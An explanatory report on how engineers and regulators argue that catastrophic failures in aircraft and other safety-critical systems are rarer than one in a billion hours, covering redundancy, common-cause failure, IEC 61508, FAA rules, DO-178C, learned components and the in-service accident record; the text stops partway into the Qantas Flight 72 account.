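# Showing that a catastrophic failure is rarer than one in a billion hours: statistical evidence and design argument

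## What a target of one failure in a billion hours asks for

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, damage the environment or do other catastrophic harm. Examples include aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, train brakes and radiation therapy machines. No such system is free of risk, so engineers work to a level of risk that society will tolerate. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable level. That level depends on how the system is used, so it differs between a commercial airliner and the same aircraft in military service.

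A failure that could kill everybody on board an aircraft must be extremely rare. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives the requirement for some civil aircraft equipment as less than one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody can run a new system long enough before it enters service to observe such a low rate. Engineers therefore argue either that the design rules the failure out or that the failure is improbable enough. Engineers and statisticians have disagreed about how much to believe such arguments since at least the early 1990s.

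### The number in years and fleets

A year has 8,760 hours, so a billion hours is about 114,000 years. A single machine that ran continuously and failed at exactly the target rate would fail once in that time on average. It could still fail in the first week, but the chance is less than one in five million.

At a rate of one failure in a billion hours, ten thousand machines running day and night would accumulate 87.6 million hours a year and have one failure about every eleven years. Airliners spend much of their time on the ground. If each of 10,000 aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet logs 30 million hours a year and averages one failure every 33 years. Over a thirty-year service life, the chance of at least one such failure somewhere in the fleet is roughly 60 percent.

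If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times worse, the same fleet would suffer three catastrophic failures a year. But an airline with ten of these aircraft would wait more than 300 years, on average, for its own first failure, and would see no hint in its own experience that anything was wrong.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if its failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, moderately reliable if it is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, and of low reliability if it is higher. They also note that designers often state the requirement per mission, for flights of one to ten hours. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

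### The basic terms

A *failure mode* is one way a system can go wrong. A household smoke alarm, for example, can stay silent during a fire or go off over burnt toast. These failure modes have separate causes and very different consequences, and a safety target applies to the dangerous one.

The *failure rate*, written λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If 1,000 alarms run for a year and nine fail, the rate is about nine in 8.76 million hours, or roughly 10⁻⁶ per hour. When the rate is constant, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

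The *operational profile* is the distribution of situations and inputs that a system encounters in use. A smoke alarm above a cooker is exposed to steam and hot fat every evening, so it may give false alarms at a very different rate from an identical one above a bed, where the air is clean nearly all the time. A failure rate therefore means little without the operational profile it applies to.

*Confidence* is how strongly the evidence supports a claimed bound on the failure rate. A person whose alarm has worked for a year and a manufacturer with records of a million alarms might both claim that fewer than one alarm in a hundred stops working in a year. The manufacturer's claim deserves far more confidence because it rests on far more evidence.

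A run-down battery disables one alarm, but a *design fault* is in every copy of the product because it is a mistake in the specification, code, training or hardware design. If the alarm's program fails to detect a certain kind of smouldering fire, a second alarm of the same model will miss it too.

Engineers nevertheless rely heavily on second alarms. A *channel* is one of several redundant subsystems that perform the same safety function, so two alarms on one landing are two channels. They are *independent* if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The probabilities then multiply, so if each alarm is dead on one day in 1,000, both are dead on one day in a million. A *common-cause failure* is one event or fault that makes several channels fail together. For example, two alarms on the same mains circuit go silent when one fuse blows. If that happens on one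 day in 100,000, the pair is dead on about eleven days in a million. The fuse causes ten of those, so better alarms would hardly improve the figure.

Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, works through the same proportions for a control system with a complex main channel and a simple backup. He assigns a probability of 10⁻³ to the main channel failing and 10⁻³ to the backup containing any fault, which gives a product of 10⁻⁶. But the claim limit in British nuclear practice did not allow anyone to claim a common-cause probability below 10⁻⁵ per operating hour. Adding that term brings the total to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the common cause.

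### Why software has a failure rate at all

Software does not wear out. Its faults are present at delivery and remain unless somebody changes the code. Butler and Finelli call software reliability meaningless in this sense, since a program either meets its specification or does not. But the input varies. If a pocket calculator gives a wrong answer for one particular pair of numbers, whether it errs today depends on what people type into it, so to an observer the errors seem to occur at random.

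Butler and Finelli turn this into a simple model. Suppose each input triggers a failure with the same small probability p. A program gets through n inputs without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If K inputs arrive per hour, then t hours bring n = Kt inputs. Because p is tiny and n is large, the expression is very nearly

P = 1 − e^(−Kpt).

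This is the formula for a device with a constant failure rate λ = Kp. A program's failure rate is therefore the number of inputs per hour, K, multiplied by the probability, p, that an input triggers a fault.

The target looks even stricter when converted to a probability of failure per input. A flight control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs on a ten-hour flight. To hold the probability of failure on that flight to 10⁻⁹, the probability per input must not exceed 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about three failures in a million billion inputs. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is ten times looser and allows 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ per input. The limit per input is also looser for systems that handle inputs less often. At one input a minute, 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to 1.67 × 10⁻¹¹ per input.

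The model makes some important simplifications. It assumes that p is constant, and Butler and Finelli point out that a probability that changed during a flight would be even harder to estimate. It also treats each input as an independent draw, but two sensor readings a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so real failures would tend to come in clusters. Finally, p depends on the operational profile as well as the program. In physical engineering, a slightly different load usually produces a slightly different response. Software, as Ladkin stresses, has many sharp decision points at which its behaviour jumps, so a small shift in the profile can produce a large shift in the failure rate.

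The same reasoning applies to a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour is fitted to data by machine learning rather than written by a programmer. Once training stops, its parameters are as fixed as lines of code, and it fails when it receives an input that it handles wrongly. The National Academies committee contrasts the 5 percent error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The gap is real, but the first figure counts errors per image and the second measures failures over time. At ten images a second, a 5 percent error rate means 1,800 wrong labels an hour, and an error rate a thousand times lower would still leave nearly two. How many of these errors become dangerous failures depends on the rest of the system. One mislabelled frame among hundreds of correct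 ones may not change what the vehicle does, but the same mistake repeated for three seconds could be fatal.

### Excluding a failure or showing that it is rare

Engineers can exclude a failure mode by construction and claim that it cannot happen under the stated assumptions, or they can accept that it can happen and show that its probability is low enough. This report calls the first approach a *correctness policy* and the second a *rareness policy*.

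One example is a twin-engine aircraft whose computer can shut down an engine to protect it from damage. The failure mode is a false command that shuts down both engines in flight.

Engineers following a correctness policy might fit a mechanical interlock that lets the automatic system close only one fuel valve at a time and leaves the other to the pilots. The computer then cannot stop both engines, whether its commands are correct or not. The engineers can support this claim without estimating how often the computer goes wrong, but they must show that they have found every path through which the computer can operate the valves, that the interlock works in every position, that the actual aircraft matches the drawings, and that maintenance will keep it that way.

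The argument fails if any assumption is false. Perhaps a later modification adds a path to the second valve, or a mechanic reassembles the interlock wrongly. The remedy can also create a failure mode of its own, such as an interlock that jams and keeps fuel flowing to a burning engine. Where the excluding is done by software, the chain of assumptions is longer. Ladkin lists some of the places where a mathematical proof about a program can lose contact with the product:

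- the requirements were inadequate to begin with;
- the design in the proof differs from the design in the product;
- the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is faulty;
- somebody has altered the processor's internal code, so that instructions no longer do what the compiler assumes.

Engineers following a rareness policy might instead give the computer two channels and let a shutdown command through only when both issue it. Suppose each channel issues a false command once in 100,000 hours. If the channels are independent, the probability that both do so in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the target. This argument depends on a sound estimate of each channel's false-command rate under the real operational profile and on the channels being independent.

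The assumption of independence is the weaker support. For physical breakdowns, Butler and Finelli find it reasonable if the channels have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding. They refuse to extend it to design faults, even when separate teams write the programs, because programming errors come from human reasoning and no physical law keeps two teams from making the same mistake. They also show how large the error can be if the assumption is wrong. Suppose two programs each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour but fail together at 10⁻⁷, a thousand times more often than multiplying their rates predicts. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures, even though the true rate would be a hundred times the target.

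Each policy leaves a different kind of doubt. Statisticians call a probability aleatory when it describes chance in the world, such as one in six for the face of a fair die, and epistemic when it describes what an assessor does not know. The interlock either contains a flaw or does not, so the assessor's uncertainty about it is epistemic. The *probability of fault-freeness*, which some authors call the probability of perfection, is the degree of belief that a system contains no design fault able to cause the failure. If an assessor puts it at 99.9 percent, the remaining 0.1 percent is the probability that every aircraft of the type has such a fault, in which case the failure rate could be almost anything. It is not a prediction of one failure in a thousand hours or in a thousand aircraft.

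In practice engineers mix the policies. They may accept a modest failure rate from a complex component, learned or not, and add a *monitor*, a simpler component that checks its output and can override it. The monitor is small enough that engineers can seriously attempt to show it is correct. The developer then sets out the whole argument and its evidence in a *safety case*, which an assessor can examine before the system is put to a stated use.

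### Reliability, confidence and good practice

"This system fails less than once in a billion hours" describes the system, "We are 99 percent confident of that" describes the evidence, and "We built it by the recommended methods" describes how the work was done. People in the industry easily confuse these statements, which causes a good part of the argument over 10⁻⁹.

The same evidence supports a stricter reliability claim when less confidence is required. Ladkin gives the case of software that has run for nearly 500,000 hours without failure, which supports a rate of no more than one failure in 100,000 hours at 99 percent confidence. At 50 percent confidence, the same record would support a bound nearly seven times tighter. Littlewood and Strigini therefore pair a claim with its confidence. They hold that the limit on what can be demonstrated depends on the system and on the evidence available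 about it, and they reject readings of their earlier work as setting a fixed limit for everyone, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand.

Careful specification, code review and proof aim to leave no faults. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that such work is evidence that software is perfect, but not direct evidence for any particular non-zero failure rate. A team that reviews its code twice as thoroughly has more reason to think the code is fault-free, but can't tell from the review whether a remaining fault would make it fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Ladkin doubts that using a method is even evidence of a better product when the method is only a name on a checklist. In his example, a summer intern verifies a design as coursework, using a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The team can then say it used "formal methods", but an assessor still knows very little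 about the software.

Some practitioners conclude that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults, because the numbers are unobtainable and make it easy for people to fool themselves. Littlewood and Strigini respect this view but disagree with it. They answer that anyone who recommends one set of practices over another is already claiming that it will lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequencies. If the calculation shows little ground for confidence in a system before it enters service, they count this as a benefit of the method. They seem right, because declining to state a probability does not reduce the uncertainty and makes it harder to see.

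### The bands of IEC 61508

Targets of this kind are used well beyond aircraft. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems in fields such as industrial process control and machinery. According to Ladkin, engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, a task that critics thought endless, and the standard instead required them to quantify risk and reduce it until it was acceptable. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A function that works continuously or often, such as a speed control, has a target in dangerous failures per hour. A function needed only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, has a target for the probability that it fails when called upon.

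| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, running continuously | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The National Academies committee suggests traffic lights as a typical SIL 1 application and fly-by-wire flight control, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, as a typical SIL 4 application. The flight control example only illustrates severity, since avionics has its own standards.

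The scale stops at 10⁻⁹ on purpose. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) sets 10⁻⁹ per hour and 10⁻⁵ per demand as the lowest targets for a single safety system, however many channels it has. It explains that these figures are what is currently achievable for relatively complex systems, and allows that a simple one may do better. Some buyers still ask for more. Littlewood and Strigini cite the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, with a requirement of 10⁻⁹ per demand. That is ten thousand times stricter than the standard's limit for a single system, and a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

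The treatment of design faults is contentious. Ladkin explains that the numerical bands govern random hardware failures, while all software failures count as "systematic", meaning that they result from design, and nobody knows very well how to assign them a rate. The third edition's drafters concede that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but they allow a developer who has met all the requirements to treat the safety function's target as achieved, so good practice is accepted in place of a measured rate. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that the standard's users could not agree on what reliability they could claim for a system built by the practices for a given SIL, and Ladkin reports that some would call the arrangement incoherent.

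The current edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) replaced the 1998 original, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for its successor. The draft of the new edition sorts artificial intelligence algorithms into three technology classes. The standard would apply as written to class I, and with additional requirements from a separate specification to class II. For class III, the draft's scope states only that the hardware running the algorithms can have a safety integrity level.

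## How aircraft makers argue for the number

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must convince a regulator that equipment failures will not bring it down. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the central requirement is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one acceptable way to comply, including the calculation that leads to the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching rule.

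### Where the figure comes from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the design of aircraft systems. That implied one such accident per ten million hours, and they wanted Concorde to do better.

The resulting limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour covered all system-related accidents together, so the manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results. The regulators found this impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic *failure conditions* and gave each an equal share of the limit. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic pressure, that one or more failures or errors bring about. The whole calculation is

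10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

All three inputs were round numbers, and none described what equipment could achieve. If an aircraft had 1,000 failure conditions instead of the assumed 100, each exactly at the limit, system failures would cause a severe accident once in a million hours, which was the rate for all causes together in the 1960s. Even 100 conditions at the limit would cause several catastrophes a year in a large fleet. The method therefore relies on most conditions being much rarer than the limit allows.

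The FAA adopted the 10⁻⁹ figure in 1982 and has kept it since. The agency justifies the figure by saying that the methods built around it have produced an acceptable level of safety in service. It does not treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate.

### Two separate demands

Under section 25.1309, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. "Extremely improbable" means that the condition is not expected to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. The figure of 10⁻⁹ appears only in the guidance to the rule, which also gives looser figures for less severe conditions.

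| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
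| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

For a very large fleet, the wording and the number conflict. In the fleet of 10,000 aircraft described earlier, a condition exactly at the limit would more likely than not occur within thirty years. The guidance also accepts a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and at that rate the chance of an occurrence in the same period would be 93 percent. The FAA gives the wording priority, so a manufacturer who meets the number has still not complied if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

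No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, so a manufacturer cannot justify a valve whose failure would crash the aircraft by showing that it has run for ten billion hours without failing. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would dismiss them, but manufacturers cannot use probabilities to make that case. A few hazards, such as jammed flight controls and bursting engine rotors, have their own rules. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability analysis, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation.

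The FAA also counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, if one leak can disable two pumps, the loss of both counts as a single failure.

### What changed in 2024

Section 25.1309 lost its ban on single failures in 1970 through a drafting mistake, although manufacturers went on observing it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the rules that took effect that September, restored the ban. The revision also applied section 25.1309 to engines and other systems that had followed separate criteria, because modern aircraft systems are too closely connected to treat separately.

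Its main subject is the *latent failure*, one that nobody notices when it happens, such as the seizure of a standby pump. The old rules set no particular limit on designs in which a latent failure left the aircraft a single further failure away from catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such latent failures where that is practical, and otherwise keep the time for which they can go unnoticed as short as possible. If a catastrophe needs only two failures and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that:

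- further protection is impractical;
- once a hidden failure has happened, the remaining probability of catastrophe is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour;
- the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a standby pump fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. Just before a test, the probability that it has failed is about 10⁻³. The main pump must then fail no more than once in a million hours to keep the probability of losing both pumps at 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the main pump fails ten times as often, mechanics must test the standby every 100 hours. A design that only just met both numerical limits in the list would have a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, so it must also meet the overall target.

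The FAA had proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for every significant latent failure. After the avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit could be burdensome, the FAA moved the broader version into guidance as one way of complying. It expects the revision to cost manufacturers little, because they already had to meet nearly identical EASA requirements.

### From hazards to a probability

The analysis starts with a *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. If one airspeed display goes blank, the pilots can read another, but if every display shows the same believable but false speed, they may stall the aircraft. The engineers classify each failure condition by severity, taking account of weather, phase of flight and crew workload. They also look at combinations, since two conditions that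 are minor separately may be hazardous together. The assessment depends on experienced people thinking of every condition that matters, because a condition they miss is never given a probability.

For very simple and conventional equipment, the FAA may accept engineering judgement without a calculation. For most hazardous and catastrophic conditions it also expects numbers, which engineers often obtain from a *fault tree*. They put the condition at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the events are independent, and approximately add at an OR gate if the probabilities are small. The finished tree yields a list of *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the condition.

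The FAA's guidance includes an example fault tree with seven minimal cut sets for a flight of two and a half hours. Their probabilities total about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. The design still breaks the 2024 rule. One reason is that a latent failure can go undetected for 1,000 hours, by which time the probability that it has occurred is 4 in 1,000.

Engineers also work upwards from the parts, using a *failure modes and effects analysis* to work out what each failure would do to the system. The FAA concedes that nobody can do this for every element of a modern microcircuit. Engineers therefore often analyse the functions of a unit instead and make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure of the unit causes the condition they are studying.

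Engineers need a failure rate for each event at the bottom of the fault tree. The FAA asks for the rate in the middle of a component's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. It prefers rates taken from the service history of similar parts in a similar environment, but admits that such data are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. Probabilities for external events can be far less certain. For a flight condition that calls for a stall warning, the guidance lists two figures that differ by a factor of 2,500: 10⁻² per flight from in-service observation and 4 × 10⁻⁶ from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

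The final result is an average probability per flight hour, but analysts may not lower the figure for a brief danger by averaging it over a long flight. If a failure matters only at landing and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight, it counts as 10⁻⁸ per hour even when the flight lasts ten hours.

Every multiplication in the tree assumes that the failures are independent, so engineers have to look for common causes. SAE, an engineering standards body, describes the methods in its handbook ARP4761A. In a *zonal safety analysis*, engineers go through the aircraft area by area, looking for equipment that could damage its neighbours and for places where an installer might run two channels' cables side by side. In a *particular risk analysis*, they take an outside threat such as a fire, a burst tyre or a lightning strike and trace everything it could damage at once. In a *common mode analysis*,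 they check whether one mistake in specification, manufacture or maintenance could cause several of the failures beneath the same AND gate.

### Three computers and the beta factor

Suppose an aircraft has three flight control computers, any one of which can fly it alone, and the loss of all three is catastrophic. Each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about once in fourteen months of continuous running. If all three work at take-off and fail independently, the probability of losing them all in a one-hour flight is

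10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹².

That is a thousand times better than the target. Now suppose that one in every hundred failures of a computer has a cause that stops all three, such as a surge in a shared power supply. Such an event happens at 1 percent of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The total becomes

(0.99 × 10⁻⁴)³ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The aircraft is now a thousand times worse than the target, although 99 percent of the failures are still independent.

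The *beta factor*, written β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from causes disabling every channel. Here it is 0.01. For n channels, each with failure rate λ, the probability of losing them all in a flight of t hours is approximately

P ≈ ((1 − β)λt)ⁿ + βλt.

The number of channels appears only in the first term. A fourth computer would reduce that term from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁶, but the total would stay at 10⁻⁶. To reach 10⁻⁹, the designers would have to reduce β to 10⁻⁵, so that no more than one failure in 100,000 was common to all the computers. They could hardly confirm this from experience, because a computer with this failure rate needs a billion hours to produce 100,000 failures. A single β also cannot represent failures shared by only some of the computers, such as a fluid leak that might reach two of the three.

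Under the FAA's definition of a single failure, engineers cannot simply estimate β and show that the second term is small. If they find that one power surge can stop all three computers, it counts as a single failure with a catastrophic effect, and they must redesign the power supply however rare surges are. They therefore follow a correctness policy towards common causes and a rareness policy towards everything else. Once they have removed every common cause they can find, they multiply the remaining probabilities as though β were zero. The resulting 10⁻¹² depends on their having found every common cause.

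### Software inside the calculation

If the three computers run the same program on the same inputs, a design fault will make them all fail at the same time. For failures of this kind β is close to 1, so redundancy gives almost no protection. The program itself would need a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Engineers used to find design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly. The FAA still accepts this for simple systems, but recognises that complex ones have too many possible states to test. For these it accepts *development assurance*, a programme of work meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the work must be.

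For software, the FAA recognises DO-178C, a standard from the American aviation body RTCA. It has five levels, based on how severe a condition the software's failure could contribute to: catastrophic (level A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or no effect on safety (E). At level C, developers must show that their tests have run every statement in the program. At level B, the tests must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program deploys the brakes when the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, developers must show that the brakes don't deploy when just one of those conditions is false, and must do so for each condition.

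*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's statement that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". IEC 61508, by contrast, ties its levels to numerical bands. An aircraft analyst therefore has no software failure rate to enter in the fault tree. The total calculated from hardware failure rates holds only if the software contains no fault that could cause the failure condition, and that claim rests on a design argument.

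A small doubt about the software can raise the expected failure rate far above the figure calculated for the hardware. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent confident that the program in the three computers has no fault that could stop them all, and thinks a faulty version would fail about once in a million hours. The expected rate from software is then 1 percent of 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is ten times the target, even though the fault tree gives 10⁻¹² for the hardware.

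The total also excludes mistakes by pilots and mechanics. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to them. The analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and the response does not overload them. Accidents in service have tested this assumption. The manufacturer must check that it is reasonable, but the check is not part of the calculation.

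### An unprovable requirement

Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) partly in response to this arrangement, which then rested on DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard. They later described their complaint as being that the authorities require a very low failure probability, recognise that nobody can prove it and turn to "some other, insufficient method of certification". They acknowledge that some readers thought this a caricature.

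They think careful development is a reasonable way to get good software, but they find little hard evidence of how much it helps. For example, nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Where the evidence falls short, they think society should keep the system out of service, accept it while openly acknowledging that confidence is limited, or set a less strict requirement for its early years. They regard the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk, and think nobody should overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

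Defenders of DO-178C reply that nobody can measure a software failure rate. Daniels and Tudor, who work in software safety, argue that the usual statistics assume the same probability of success on every run, whereas most programs carry information over from one run to the next. They describe a program with a counter that can go no higher than 65,535. The program works correctly 65,535 times, then the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. A statistician who had watched every correct run would be very confident in the program, even though it was certain to fail on the next run. Littlewood and Strigini, who are among the critics, report that people cite their work to argue that it was right to certify software without demonstrating 10⁻⁹, since nobody can demonstrate it.

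This counterargument is a good reason not to put an invented software failure rate into a fault tree, but it does not show that the software fails rarely enough. The critics have the better case about what the evidence supports, but they have no practical way to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for complex software either, as they acknowledged in 1993.

Regulators have differed over how far to trust development assurance. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA does not accept it as the only protection against a common error that would disable all the flight controls. EASA also wants independence, and encourages having separate teams write different programs for the same task. The FAA took a different view, and in 2022 the two agencies were trying to reconcile their positions. Daniels and Tudor doubt that separate teams help as much as EASA believes, because in experiments, separately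 written programs have shared faults.

### Where learned components fit

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to address learned components separately. EASA has a concept paper and a 2025 rulemaking proposal, the FAA has a roadmap, and SAE has worked with the European standards body EUROCAE on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Applying the existing method to a learned component shows why such components need separate treatment.

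A hazard assessment concerns what a system does, not how it works, so using a neural network does not make the assessment harder. A camera system that uses one to locate the runway during an approach can fail by giving no position or a false one. The FAA makes the same point about equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but its failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction.

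The fault tree is harder to quantify because a new network has no service history, and its error rate may change with fog, low sun, snow or unfamiliar runway markings. Three copies of the network will make the same mistake when given the same image, so they are not independent channels and β is again close to 1.

Development assurance is also harder to apply to neural networks. The FAA expects developers to show that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a runway, so the training images must serve as part of the requirement, and the developers must argue that the images cover everything the aircraft will encounter. The tests for levels A to C are also much less useful, because a neural network's program is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and a single image may run nearly every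 statement in it, whatever the network has learned.

Engineers can respond by giving the network a less critical job. If the pilots use its position only to cross-check their conventional instruments, a false position might count as a major failure condition, with a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Engineers can also keep the network in the critical job and add a conventional monitor. For systems too new to have adequate data, the FAA recommends extra caution in the analysis or the design, which here would mean assuming that the network will sometimes be dangerously wrong. If it gives a dangerous position once in 1,000 hours, the monitor must miss no more than one in a million of those errors. It must be that reliable when the network is wrong, which may well be in fog. A monitor that checks the position against radio signals could still work in fog, but one that relies on a second camera could fail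 too.

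## What aircraft in service have shown

Jet airliners have flown enough hours to test some of the predictions that manufacturers made before certification. The overall record is much better than the targets required, but it is weaker evidence about any single failure condition. Several accidents and incidents have also exposed mistakes in the arguments that supported the predictions.

### Flight hours and fatal accidents

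Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets heavier than 27 tonnes. These jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, bringing their total since 1959 to 1.969 billion. The total was 1.26 billion at the end of 2014, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, so the fleet flew about 650 million hours from 2016 to 2025.

The table compares this record with the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, both for one catastrophic failure condition and for the assumed 100.

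| | 2025 | 2016 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 78.3 million | About 650 million |
| Catastrophes expected from one condition at the limit | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Catastrophes expected from 100 conditions at the limit | 8 | 65 |
| Fatal accidents from all causes in Boeing's count | 3 | 31 |

The fleet had fewer than half as many fatal accidents from all causes as the target would have allowed from system failures alone. Boeing's regional tables attribute five of the 31 accidents to the failure of a system, component or engine. At least one more, the 2018 crash of a 737 MAX off Indonesia, belongs with them. The tables show no accidents from such failures for airlines in Asia and the Pacific, so they must list that crash under another heading, probably loss of control. They count the MAX crash in Ethiopia five months later, which happened after the same software intervened, as a system failure.

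Six accidents in 650 million hours is about one in 100 million hours, a tenth of the allowed rate. Even this may overstate the rate of failures that a fault tree is meant to cover. The six probably include the November 2025 accident in which an engine came off the wing of a UPS cargo jet, and engineers assess structural strength under separate rules.

Boeing also leaves out accidents whose cause is still undetermined. It therefore lists no hull losses for the 787, although an Air India 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025. Only one of the 242 people on board survived, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). If investigators blame a system failure, the count will rise to seven, but the rate will barely change.

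Dividing the observed rate among 100 conditions gives an average of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for each. This is evidence that the certification method works on the whole. But the figure averages over dozens of aircraft types, so a dangerous condition on one new type would hardly affect it.

### What a clean record can support

Suppose a failure condition has never occurred in 10⁸ flight hours, which is more than a year of flying by the world fleet. If its true rate were 10⁻⁸ per hour, the expected number of occurrences would be one, and the chance of seeing none would be 37 percent. If the rate were 10⁻⁹, that chance would be 90 percent. A clean record is unsurprising in both cases, so it cannot show which rate is correct.

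The clean record does count against much higher rates. At 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the fleet would have had only a 5 percent chance of such a record. The evidence therefore supports a bound near 10⁻⁸. To support 10⁻⁹ equally well, the fleet would need about three billion hours without the failure, by the formula in the next section. Western-built jets have never flown that many hours in total, and flying them at the 2025 rate would take 38 years. All the jets would also have to carry the same equipment for those hours to count.

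The record for a single design is far shorter. The Airbus A330 and A340, which share a flight control system, flew 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, and one of those flights exposed a design mistake.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the movement to a command from the flight control computers.

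These computers push the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes dangerously high. They received a value from each of three sensor units, normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three values for consistency. If unit 1 or 2 disagreed with the others, the computers kept using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next value as valid.

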